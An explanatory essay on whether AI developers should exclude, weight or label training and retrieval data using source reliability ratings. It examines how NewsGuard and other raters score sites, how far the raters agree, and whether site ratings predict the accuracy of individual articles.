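# Should AI training and retrieval filter data by source reliability ratings?

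## What source reliability ratings are and how an AI developer could use them

A source reliability rating is a score that an outside organisation gives to a whole website or news outlet to show how far readers can rely on what it publishes. Raters usually attach the score to a domain, such as reuters.com, and apply it to every page there. Readers, advertisers and researchers have used such ratings for about a decade. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could use them too, since their models take in text from a vast number of sites whose quality varies widely.

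NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, gives China Daily, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, 44.5 points out of 100. (The score comes from *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, a June 2026 article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard also rates.) Suppose a developer collecting training text finds a China Daily article about the opening of a railway line, which may well be accurate. The developer could keep the article, give it less weight than other pages, attach a note on its source, or drop it along with everything else from the site. Fortune (2026) reported that a paper in *Nature* studied Chinese media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, and found signs that several Claude and GPT models had been trained on text from state-coordinated media.

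The 44.5 is a source-level rating, which NewsGuard could have produced without anyone there reading the railway article. It is separate from article-level accuracy, which is whether that article is true and not misleading.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard publishes its rules in detail and markets its scores to AI companies. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated on April 14, 2026, lists nine criteria on which a site can earn points.

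| Group | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (75) | Does not publish false or seriously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| | Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| | Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| | Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| | Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Transparency (25) | Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
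| | Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| | Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| | Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard scores every criterion as pass or fail. It accepts that this makes the ratings somewhat less precise, because it considers partial points unworkable when people rate thousands of sites. A site also gets the points for any criterion that does not apply to it, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads.

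The total places the site in one of five bands. A perfect 100 earns "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible" and 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard describes sites at 40 to 59 ("Proceed with Caution") and below 40 ("Proceed with Maximum Caution") as unreliable. That makes 60 the obvious threshold below which to treat a source as unreliable. NewsGuard used to mark sites green if they scored 60 or above and red if they scored lower. Its *Note to Users* explains that the company dropped the colours because a two-way split hid real differences, such as that between a site at 65 and one at 95.

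NewsGuard describes satire sites and platforms that mainly host user posts with little vetting, but it doesn't score them. A developer who filters at a score of 60 therefore needs a separate rule for these sites.

A NewsGuard analyst rates a site by examining it and drafting a report, called the Nutrition Label, that gives a verdict on each criterion and the evidence for it. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard tries to reach the publisher for comment before publication and includes any reply in the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the text. A publisher who still disagrees can file a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its site. NewsGuard aims to update every rating at least once a year. Objections sometimes lead to changes sooner. For example, the Free Beacon disputed a passage in its label in which NewsGuard accused it of making a false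 claim about voter registration software, and NewsGuard removed the passage without conceding an error. The passage had not affected the outlet's score of 80.

As that 80 shows, much of the total can depend on things other than false statements. The Washington Free Beacon says it lost 7.5 points because it discloses its owner only on its terms-of-service page, and 12.5 because it does not declare its conservative outlook. China Daily passes the 22-point criterion on false content and loses its points elsewhere. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that China Daily did not publish false or egregiously misleading claims often enough to fail. He also conceded that, because China controls information so tightly, the site may publish falsehoods that nobody can disprove with the available evidence.

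A developer can't tell from a score near the threshold whether a site publishes false content or is careful but secretive. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78 and count as "Generally Credible". NewsGuard lists that failure as a possible reason for failing the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting too, but a site that failed only those two criteria would still score exactly 60. A site with no significant falsehoods could score 50 if it failed the four transparency criteria and those on corrections and opinion.

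### What other raters measure

Raters judge a source by its record of false claims, its openness about who owns, funds and writes it, and its political bias. NewsGuard combines false claims and transparency into a single score. It awards no points for a political position, but a site can lose 12.5 points for hiding one. Other raters combine these factors differently.

Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers for this largely US-focused rating site read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source. They place the source on a bias scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and, separately, on a factual scale from 0 (best) to 10. The factual score is a weighted average:

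factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × poor sourcing + 0.25 × lack of transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

The fact-check component adds one point, up to ten points, for each failed fact check in the past five years that the source hasn't corrected. A source with four such failures and scores of 6, 7 and 6 on the other components gets an overall score of 5.45, which Media Bias/Fact Check calls "Mixed".

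Its overall credibility rating is a separate score that gives up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for traffic and one for ten years of existence, and subtracts points where the press is unfree. A small new outlet in a free country with a "High" factual rating starts with three points. It gets three more if reviewers judge it "Least Biased", and the total of six means high credibility, but it gets only one more if they place it on the left or the right, which means medium credibility. A developer who filtered on this rating would be filtering partly by politics and audience size, perhaps without noticing.

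Ad Fontes Media, the company behind the Media Bias Chart, rates sources by scoring individual articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, describes how a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst each score an article from 0 to 64 for reliability and from −42 to +42 for bias. If their scores are within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise, the analysts discuss the article, and a second panel takes over if they cannot agree. The company needs at least 15 scored articles to rate a website, and staff choose prominent articles rather than a random sample. Articles that score below 24 for reliability get extra weight, which pulls the source's overall score below the plain average, because the company considers a source with even 5% inaccurate or fabricated content highly unreliable. Otero and colleagues also report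 a machine-learning model that scores about 150,000 articles a day and is, on average, within about four points of the human analysts.

Science Feedback, a non-profit that publishes scientists' reviews of claims in the media, has compiled *Consensus Credibility Scores* for 24,118 domains. It took existing lists from many raters, including Ad Fontes, Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's volunteer editors, converted each to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results for each domain. The conversion takes a good deal of judgement. For example, every site on an Italian blacklist gets a 0, while 6,246 domains get a 1 from a ranking of research centres. For lists of individual fact-checked pages, Science Feedback divides a site's tally by its traffic, because popular sites publish more and attract more scrutiny. The BBC, which it regards as generally trustworthy, appears more than 100 times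 in those lists. Media Bias/Fact Check's published formula for counting failures does not adjust for traffic.

### Pretraining, retrieval and the three operations

A language model takes in outside text at two main points. One is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. It receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and the training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write fluently and reproduce many facts, but it has no readily available record of which site it learned each one from. A developer who decides after pretraining to exclude China Daily therefore cannot simply delete the newspaper's influence from the finished model.

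Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. Software fetches documents from the web or a private store and passes them to the model with the question, so the model can base its answer on them. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for programmers, describes a tool that does this and returns answers with citations. A developer can change how retrieval treats a source overnight, without retraining the model.

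A developer can apply ratings during pretraining or retrieval, in one of three ways. One is exclusion, which removes every document from sources rated below a threshold. During pretraining, this would keep the railway article out of the training data, and during retrieval it would keep the article out of the search results, however well it matched the question.

Weighting keeps all sources but gives higher-rated ones more influence. In pretraining, a developer could sample documents in proportion to their weights, so that a page with a weight of 0.5 appeared half as often as a page with a weight of 1. Exclusion is the extreme case, in which sources below the threshold get a weight of 0 and those above it get a weight of 1. In retrieval, the search software could multiply each document's relevance to the question by its source's weight. The China Daily article would then appear only when it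 was much more relevant than the alternatives.

A source label is text attached to a document to give the model information about where it came from or how reliable the source is, such as a first line reading "Chinese state-owned newspaper, reliability score 44.5". In pretraining, developers hope the model learns to connect the label with the kind of content that follows. In retrieval, the label appears next to the passage, and the model can discount the passage accordingly. Other labels are only for human readers. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension to show its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. These scores may help the reader judge an answer, but they have no effect on how the model wrote it.

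All three operations need a rule for sites without a rating. NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for about 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. A developer instead needs to know what share of the sites or pages in its own collection have a rating, and a web-scale collection also includes shops, forums, manuals and personal pages. NewsGuard cautions that a missing rating does not mean a site is either reliable or unreliable, so the ratings cannot justify dropping all unrated pages or keeping them all.

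Some AI systems already exclude sources at retrieval. NewsGuard runs a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that answers only from an inventory of more than 12,000 sites. It excludes sites that score below 60, are run by foreign adversaries, or promote provably false claims. The rule on false claims is needed because, as the arithmetic above shows, a site can fail on false content and still reach 60. Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude make their own lists of domains to either allow or block in the model's web searches.

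Filtering pretraining data remains a proposal, at least for NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard's sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers the ratings for both model training and retrieval. But in the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker’*, Skibinski said that no AI company had licensed the ratings of domestic news sites, and that the only data any had bought was for excluding state-run media from results. He also did not really see how developers would use the data for training. Anthropic and Microsoft both told the same outlet that they do not train on it.

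### The argument for filtering

NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that leading AI models rely on claims from the internet regardless of the source, so a propagandist can succeed by publishing in volume. It cites a Russian operation that published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims. Rating sources could defend against this with little work, because one judgement about a site covers everything on it. For that defence to justify filtering, five premises have to hold.

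1. Competent raters agree. If careful organisations often put the same site on opposite sides of the threshold, the content of the filter depends on whose ratings the developer happened to license.
2. A source's rating predicts the accuracy of its individual articles. Models learn from and quote particular pages, and a site's average may reveal little about any one of them.
3. The ratings do not penalise a political side beyond real differences in accuracy. A difference in how ratings treat left-leaning and right-leaning sources is a political skew, and a model could inherit it.
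4. Using the ratings makes models more truthful, meaning that on a stated test their statements match the facts more often.
5. The gain outweighs what is lost, and the developer can justify the choice of rater to the people it affects.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Raters might agree closely because they all reward the same visible features, such as a corrections page and a named owner, even if those features had little to do with whether the articles were true. Ratings might predict accuracy well overall but still be politically skewed if most of their errors affected one side. Even flawless ratings might not make a model more truthful, for instance if it had already learned to discount bad sources or needed examples of false claims to recognise them. And a filter that did improve truthfulness could still have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. Dropping China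 Daily removes the accurate railway article along with the propaganda, as well as some evidence of what the Chinese government wants readers abroad to believe. It also imposes one company's judgement on users who never chose that company and may not know it was involved.

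## Whether the raters agree with one another

Two raters can agree on which sites are better and still disagree on which ones a developer should drop. Suppose rater A gives three sites 90, 70 and 50 points, and rater B gives them 75, 55 and 35. They rank the sites identically, but a developer who excludes sites scoring below 60 would drop one site using A's ratings and two using B's. The raters could also agree on the ranking and both be wrong, for example if the site they put last published the most accurate articles. Agreement on ranking, agreement at a threshold and correctness therefore each need separate evidence.

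Most studies measure agreement on ranking and report it as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other. Raters A and B have a correlation of 1 even though B is always 15 points harsher, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation.

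### Six sets of ratings

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 domains. Three came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. Jana Lasser and other researchers had compiled a fourth for *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, a 2022 study of the links that politicians post. Lin and colleagues rescaled every set to run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest).

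| Set | Domains | What the ratings rest on |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine pass-or-fail criteria |
| Lasser's list | 4,767 | Several organisations' lists of problematic sites, merged |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Reviewers' judgements of factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Sites with a low credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check |
| Ad Fontes | 283 | Analysts' scores for individual articles |
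| Professional fact-checkers | 60 | How far eight fact-checkers trusted each site |

The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged widely, from 0.32 to 0.86, which Lin and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets have in common, which is about three quarters for the most strongly correlated pair and only a tenth for the weakest.

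Each correlation covers only the sites that both raters had scored, often a small number. NewsGuard shared 1,691 domains with Media Bias/Fact Check, 264 with Ad Fontes and 44 with the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' 60 sites were also an easy test in one respect, since they were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 highly partisan ones and 18 that produced fake news. Raters may agree that National Public Radio is more reliable than a fake news site but disagree about which of two regional newspapers is more reliable.

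To get one score for every domain, Lin and colleagues first filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from existing ones. Their software used sites with several ratings to model how different raters' scores relate, then predicted the missing scores and refined its predictions over repeated passes. Since the fact-checkers had rated only 60 sites, more than 99% of the scores in their column are estimates. The team produced several completed tables with different settings and kept the one in which the raters' scores correlated most strongly on average. Because that choice favours agreement, the evidence that raters agree has to come from the original scores.

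Lin and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which condenses many related columns of numbers into a few. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that preserves as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the sites differ. The data had 16 columns, because some raters score more than one quality. If the columns had been unrelated, the first component would have captured about 6% of the variance. It captured 68%, which suggests that most of the ratings reflect one underlying judgement of quality. This figure somewhat overstates the raters' agreement, because several columns were just the mean or the minimum of two others.

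### What happens at a threshold

The combined scores range from 1.00 for the news agency Reuters to 0.00 for Natural News, a site known for false health claims. For some sites in between, a developer's choice of rater matters a great deal.

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser's list | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
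| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Natural News | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some of the values for Reuters and Natural News may be estimates, but those for the three sites in between are actual ratings. At a threshold of 0.60, Reuters passes and Natural News fails in every column. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, passes with Media Bias/Fact Check and narrowly passes with Ad Fontes, but the fact-checkers gave it only 0.03, below the 0.07 for Natural News in their column. This may be because the fact-checkers rated how far they trusted each site, while Media Bias/Fact Check uses a formula to score a site's record and bias. A partisan site that reports real events could score well on its record and still inspire little trust.

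The combined score hides this disagreement. Common Dreams and Fox News score within 0.01 of each other, although the four raters roughly agree about Fox News and differ widely on Common Dreams. A developer who averages several raters' scores would do well to record their spread too, and to treat a site differently when its middling score comes from disagreement among the raters.

Lin and colleagues also show how much the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the rating scale. Of the sites the fact-checkers rated, 80% score below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of that gap comes from the choice of sites, because two thirds of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were partisan or fake news sites. But the fact-checkers were also harsher. About 48 of their sites scored below 0.60, so even if all 40 partisan and fake news sites did, about eight of the 20 mainstream outlets must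 have too. The Chicago Tribune scored 0.58 with the fact-checkers and at least 0.83 with every other rater in the table.

One remedy is to convert scores to ranks, so that a threshold removes the same share of every rater's list. Science Feedback does this with Ad Fontes scores in its combined score, giving the lowest-ranked outlet 0 and the highest-ranked 1. But most outlets on the Ad Fontes list scored well, and the conversion still puts about 60% of the list below 0.60, including some outlets that Ad Fontes considers decent, so ranks are comparable only between lists that cover similar sites.

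*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared ratings of the same 31 Italian news sites by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that scores sites for their risk of carrying disinformation. Pratelli and Petrocchi had worked on the Index's Italian assessment. At thresholds of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for the Index, 20 sites passed both ratings and four failed both. The raters disagreed on the other seven, which NewsGuard passed and the Index failed.

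NewsGuard and the Index agreed on 24 of the 31 sites (77.4%), but two raters who gave out the same numbers of passes and fails at random would agree on about 61%. The difference is large for a developer, since filtering with NewsGuard would remove four sites and filtering with the Index would remove 11. But in all seven disputes the Index failed a site that NewsGuard passed, so the two may well have ranked the sites similarly and set different thresholds for passing.

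Pratelli and Petrocchi also matched the two raters' criteria and checked how often their results agreed. The raters agreed on misleading headlines for 97% of the sites and on separating news from opinion for all of them. They agreed on disclosing ownership and financing for only 32%, and on revealing who is in charge for 16%. One would expect the reverse, because anyone can look up whether a site names its owner, whereas judging a headline takes interpretation. Some of the disagreement arose because the transparency criteria often matched only partially. The two teams also visited the sites at different times and may have had different instructions. Still, the result counts against the suspicion that raters agree mainly because they all check for the same visible features.

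Raters agree much more about the most and least reliable sites. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* compares NewsGuard's ratings with other researchers' lists of fake news publishers and mainstream news sites. NewsGuard rated 88% of the listed fake news publishers as unreliable and 99% of the listed mainstream sites as reliable. A developer who wanted to remove only the worst sites would therefore get much the same filter from any serious rater.

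### How one rater changes over time and across countries

A developer who chooses a single rater still has to decide which version of its ratings to use. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined NewsGuard's database from 2019 onwards and found that ratings and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. The following figures come from a summary of the paper on the media researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. Between March 2019 and September 2024, the database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6 because newly added sites had low scores. Older sites mostly kept theirs. NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average but changed its score only about every 570 days.

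Even rare changes can matter if they happen near the threshold. Lasser's study of politicians counted a link as untrustworthy if the site scored below 60. Lühring and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same links with six editions of the database from different dates. With some editions, 2–3% of the links that Republican politicians shared counted as untrustworthy, and with others 8% did. For the AfD, a far-right German party, the share roughly doubled with the 2024 edition. Almost all of that increase came from bild.de, the website of Germany's largest tabloid, whose score had fallen below 60. When the researchers used the scores themselves instead of a pass or fail, the results hardly varied between editions.

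This gives AI developers a reason to weight sources by their scores rather than exclude those below a cutoff. Suppose a large newspaper's score slips from 62 to 57. If the developer weights pages in proportion to the score, the newspaper's influence falls by about 8%, but a cutoff of 60 removes it entirely. In retrieval, the developer can restore the newspaper when its score recovers, but a finished model will still reflect the score from the day the developer downloaded the ratings.

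Average scores also differ by country. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), an account of the study from the lead researchers' institute, gives averages of 57 for American sources, 65 for French, 71 for Italian and 77 for both German and Austrian. A threshold of 60 is therefore above the American average but 17 points below the German one. Jula Lühring, the lead author, attributes the low American average to small partisan sites that lack editorial standards and disclose little about themselves, so the difference may well be real. But about 76% of the rated sources are American, which leaves fewer than 3,000 for all other countries. A developer filtering text from around the world would have good coverage of American news but much thinner coverage of news from elsewhere.

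In *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, their slides for a 2025 conference, Lühring and her colleagues recommend NewsGuard for research, using its full scores rather than a pass or fail. They also list as a drawback that outsiders can neither reproduce nor validate the ratings. Stability over time doesn't remove this drawback, because a rater can give the same wrong score year after year.

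### Ratings made by language models

Human raters will never rate most of the web, so a developer might ask a language model to rate the rest. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which Yang and Menczer published in 2023 and later extended to models from 2024, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model only a site's domain and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. The 7,523 domains came from Lin and colleagues' combined list, whose scores served as the expert standard.

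On the 3,077 domains that all nine models rated, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the scores of the experts whose judgement they were meant to reproduce. The models came from three companies, but Yang and Menczer suspect that they repeat descriptions of news sites from their training data, much of which they probably share. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine raters who had investigated the sites separately.

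The models also made plain mistakes. Five of the nine confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with aldf.org, the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, and smaller ones made more errors. Most refusals involved obscure sites, which are the ones a developer would most want a model to rate.

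The ratings also had a political tilt. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert score from each model's score and compared the results for outlets with mainly Democratic and mainly Republican audiences. All but two of the nine models, GPT-4 and o1-mini, favoured the left-leaning outlets by a statistically significant margin. Because the experts' scores are the baseline, this tilt is in addition to any the experts have. When the researchers told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. Telling them to identify as Independents brought their ratings closer to the experts'.

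In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. Like the human raters, the models agreed about the best and worst sites but disagreed about those in the middle. Of the sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check gives medium credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash called about half unreliable.

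Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage text. Gemini's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 means no mistakes, fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had evidently relied mostly on each site's reputation, learned in training, and much less on what the site had published.

These models are old by now, and later ones have come closer to the experts in at least one test. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three open-weight models rate 47 American and German outlets and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with Media Bias/Fact Check. The test was easier than Yang and Menczer's because the outlets were well known enough to appear in opinion surveys. Two of the models sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check when explaining their answers, and Wenzel Neves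 and colleagues conclude that the expert ratings were in these models' training data. If a model has memorised a rating, its agreement with the rater is not independent evidence, and memorised ratings don't help with the unrated sites for which a developer would need the model.

### From agreement to truth

Lin and colleagues argue that the differences raters find between sites may be real, because raters with different methods arrive at similar rankings. This is a reasonable inference if the raters work independently, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they influence one another.

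Some of the six sets depend on others. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. Lasser's list compiles other organisations' lists. The Iffy index also creates some accidental disagreement, because Lin and colleagues gave a 1 to every site that was not on it. The site whatdoesitmean.com therefore has a 1.00 there, but a 0.11 from Media Bias/Fact Check and a 0.00 from the fact-checkers. Newer combined scores also depend on existing sets, and Science Feedback's takes its Ad Fontes ratings from the file that Lin and colleagues published.

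Raters who work independently can still share criteria. Pratelli and Petrocchi found that each of NewsGuard's nine criteria has at least a partial counterpart in the Global Disinformation Index, so a poorly chosen criterion could mislead both. Raters can also miss the same falsehoods. Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed fact checks, and NewsGuard looks for claims that somebody has shown to be false, so neither lowers a site's rating for a falsehood that nobody has investigated. NewsGuard concedes that China Daily may publish falsehoods nobody can disprove, and the same problem would apply to any rater that works this way.

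A simple model shows why adding more raters does not solve this. Write the score that rater *i* gives a site as

score = q + b + eᵢ

where q is the site's true quality, b is an error that all raters share about that site, and eᵢ is rater *i*'s own error. Averaging many raters makes the individual errors cancel out, but b is the same in every score and survives untouched. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three terms are unrelated and that true quality accounts for 40% of the variation in scores, shared error for 40% and individual error for 20%. Any two raters will then have a correlation of 0.80, which looks excellent. But each rater's correlation with true quality is only 0.63, and averaging an unlimited number of raters raises it to no more than 0.71. If there were no shared error and true quality accounted for 80% of the variation, the raters would still correlate at 0.80 with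 one another, but each would correlate at 0.89 with the truth. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

Lin and colleagues concede that although combining ratings dilutes the biases of any single rater, a bias common to all the sources will show up in the combined score. The nine language models are a warning, since they agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the experts.

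Agreement also depends on who counts as a competent rater. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 27 American outlets with a survey of public trust in them. The ratings correlated with trust among Democrats (0.72) and Independents (0.77), but had no statistically significant correlation with trust among Republicans. Republicans might be misjudging the outlets, or Media Bias/Fact Check and the other two groups might share an error that Republicans do not. Settling this would take evidence other than ratings and opinion surveys, starting with whether articles on highly rated sites are more often true.

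## Whether a source's rating predicts the accuracy of one article

A rating can be right about a site overall but poorly predict the accuracy of any one article. Ad Fontes's 5% limit on inaccurate or fabricated content may be a sensible standard for a news outlet, but a developer who dropped a site exactly at that limit would lose 19 accurate articles for every inaccurate one removed.

The effect of exclusion depends on how common false articles are on each side of the threshold. Let L be the share of articles on low-rated sites that are false, H the share on high-rated sites, and w the fraction of the collection that comes from low-rated sites. Then

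false share before exclusion = w × L + (1 − w) × H

false share after exclusion = H

accurate articles lost, as a share of the collection = w × (1 − L)

Excluding low-rated sources can't bring the share of false articles below H, the share among high-rated sources. It also achieves little unless L, the share among low-rated sources, is much larger than H. Neither number can be determined from the ratings, so measuring them requires checking individual articles.

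### What coders found in 706 political articles

In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) labelled American political news outlets as reliable or unreliable using NewsGuard's ratings, and as left or right using a list by BuzzFeed. They drew 1,000 articles from the first ten days of February 2018, with 250 from each combination of reliability and political leaning.

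Two journalism doctoral students, trained alongside a journalism professor, checked the articles against fact-checking sites, primary sources and coverage in reputable outlets. An article was "mostly true" if it got all significant details right and presented opinion as opinion. It was "a mix of true and false" if at least one major claim or the headline was exaggerated, speculative, out of context or otherwise misleading. It was "mostly false" if its central claim was false, or if many of its claims were wrong or lacked essential context.

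The team dropped 93 articles that weren't about US politics, 104 that favoured neither side and 97 that nobody could verify, such as pure opinion. Of the remaining 706, the coders found 516 mostly true, 169 mixed and 21 mostly false. Park and colleagues counted the mixed articles as false, for a total of 190 false articles.

They then compared these verdicts with the outlets' labels, leaving out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, which BuzzFeed's list placed in the centre.

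| | False or mixed | Mostly true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated outlets | 118 | 250 | 368 |
| High-rated outlets | 72 | 222 | 294 |
| All | 190 | 472 | 662 |

The outlet's label matched the coders' verdict for 340 of the 662 articles, or 51%, which Park and colleagues compare to flipping a coin. A developer who excluded the low-rated outlets would remove 118 of the 190 false or mixed articles (62%) but also 250 of the 472 true ones (53%). The share of false or mixed articles would fall from 28.7% to 24.5%. Removing the same number of articles (368) at random would eliminate about 106 false or mixed ones, about 12 fewer than filtering by rating.

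The outlets themselves differed enormously, often in ways their labels did not reflect.

| Outlet | Leaning | Label | Articles | False or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontPage Magazine | Right | Unreliable | 23 | 18 (78%) |
| Palmer Report | Left | Unreliable | 63 | 47 (75%) |
| Breitbart | Right | Unreliable | 80 | 18 (23%) |
| Bipartisan Report | Left | Unreliable | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| News Busters | Right | Reliable | 79 | 32 (41%) |
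| National Review | Right | Reliable | 37 | 9 (24%) |
| Salon | Left | Reliable | 76 | 4 (5%) |

This evidence supports Palmer Report's low rating, but Bipartisan Report did better than News Busters, which NewsGuard rated as reliable. The overall result depends heavily on Palmer Report. Without it, 23% of the articles from low-rated outlets were false or mixed, compared with 24% of those from high-rated outlets.

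Better labels would have helped, but only partly. With hindsight, a developer could exclude only the three outlets where most articles were false or mixed: FrontPage Magazine, Palmer Report and the Daily Signal (which had just six articles in the sample). This would remove 69 false or mixed articles and only 23 true ones, a far better ratio than NewsGuard's labels achieved. But the other 121 false or mixed articles would remain. They appeared on sites where at least half the articles were true, so excluding any of those sites would remove at least as many true articles as false or mixed ones.

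### The left-right breakdown

Based on the outlets' labels, 210 articles from left-leaning outlets were false, but the coders found only 78 left-leaning articles that were false or mixed. For right-leaning articles, the counts were 158 and 112. (One of the paper's tables swaps the coders' counts of true and false right-leaning articles, so these figures follow its other tables, which agree with one another.) Park and colleagues suggest that source labels may be much less accurate for left-leaning articles than for right-leaning ones.

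That reading is doubtful because the team deliberately drew half of each side's articles from low-rated outlets, so the figures of 210 and 158 largely reflect how it built the sample. Comparing low-rated and high-rated outlets on the same side is more informative.

| | False or mixed at low-rated outlets | False or mixed at high-rated outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 68 of 210 (32%) | 16 of 139 (12%) |
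| Right-leaning outlets | 50 of 158 (32%) | 56 of 155 (36%) |

By this measure the labels worked better on the left, where low-rated outlets were nearly three times as likely as high-rated ones to publish a false or mixed article. On the right, the high-rated outlets did slightly worse than the low-rated ones. One outlet on each side accounts for nearly all of both differences. Without Palmer Report, the figures on the left are 14% and 12%, and without News Busters, both figures on the right are 32%. About 17 outlets are too few to show whether NewsGuard's ratings are generally more accurate for one side.

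### How much the choice of sites matters

Several of Park and colleagues' choices made the ratings look worse than they would in a typical collection. BuzzFeed's list consists mostly of partisan outlets, so the sample has few of the mainstream sites that raters agree are reliable. The coders found all 44 CNN and NPR articles mostly true, and with those included as reliable, exclusion would cut the false share from 26.9% to 21.3%. The 104 neutral articles the team dropped may well have been more accurate than the rest, and more common at high-rated outlets.

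Counting mixed articles as false treats a largely accurate report with one exaggerated claim the same as an invented story. Only 21 of the 190 were mostly false, and Park and colleagues don't break those down by outlet. If most came from low-rated outlets, the ratings would be better at removing the worst articles than the 51% suggests.

Other features of the study could have made the ratings look more predictive than they are. The coders used coverage in reputable outlets as evidence, so a site's reputation could indirectly affect their verdict on an article's accuracy. The paper says the outlet's name was hidden from the coders when they judged political leaning, but doesn't say whether it was hidden when they judged accuracy.

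A sample with more contrast gives a very different result. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) used the most popular article each day from each of five groups of sites: one liberal mainstream, one conservative mainstream, and three from an existing list of low-quality news sources. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, judged each article within about a day. In one set of 155 articles, their most common verdict was "true" for 102, "false or misleading" for 37 and "could not determine" for 16.

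If every group supplied one article a day, about 93 of the 155 articles came from low-quality sites, and the fact-checkers found at most 40% of those false or misleading. So even on sites listed as bad sources, most articles probably passed the fact-check or were left undecided.

But articles from the mainstream sites were true much more often. The team's second experiment had 4,252 participants, and the counts suggest that each rated one article. Of these participants, 1,725 rated a true article from a mainstream site, 1,298 a true article from a low-quality site, and 1,010 a false or misleading article. Mainstream sites supplied two of the five articles each day, so about 1,700 participants should have seen a mainstream article of any kind. The fact-checkers must therefore have judged nearly all the mainstream articles true, and nearly all the false ones must have come from low-quality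 sites. Excluding those sites would have removed almost every false article, but also a somewhat larger number of true ones.

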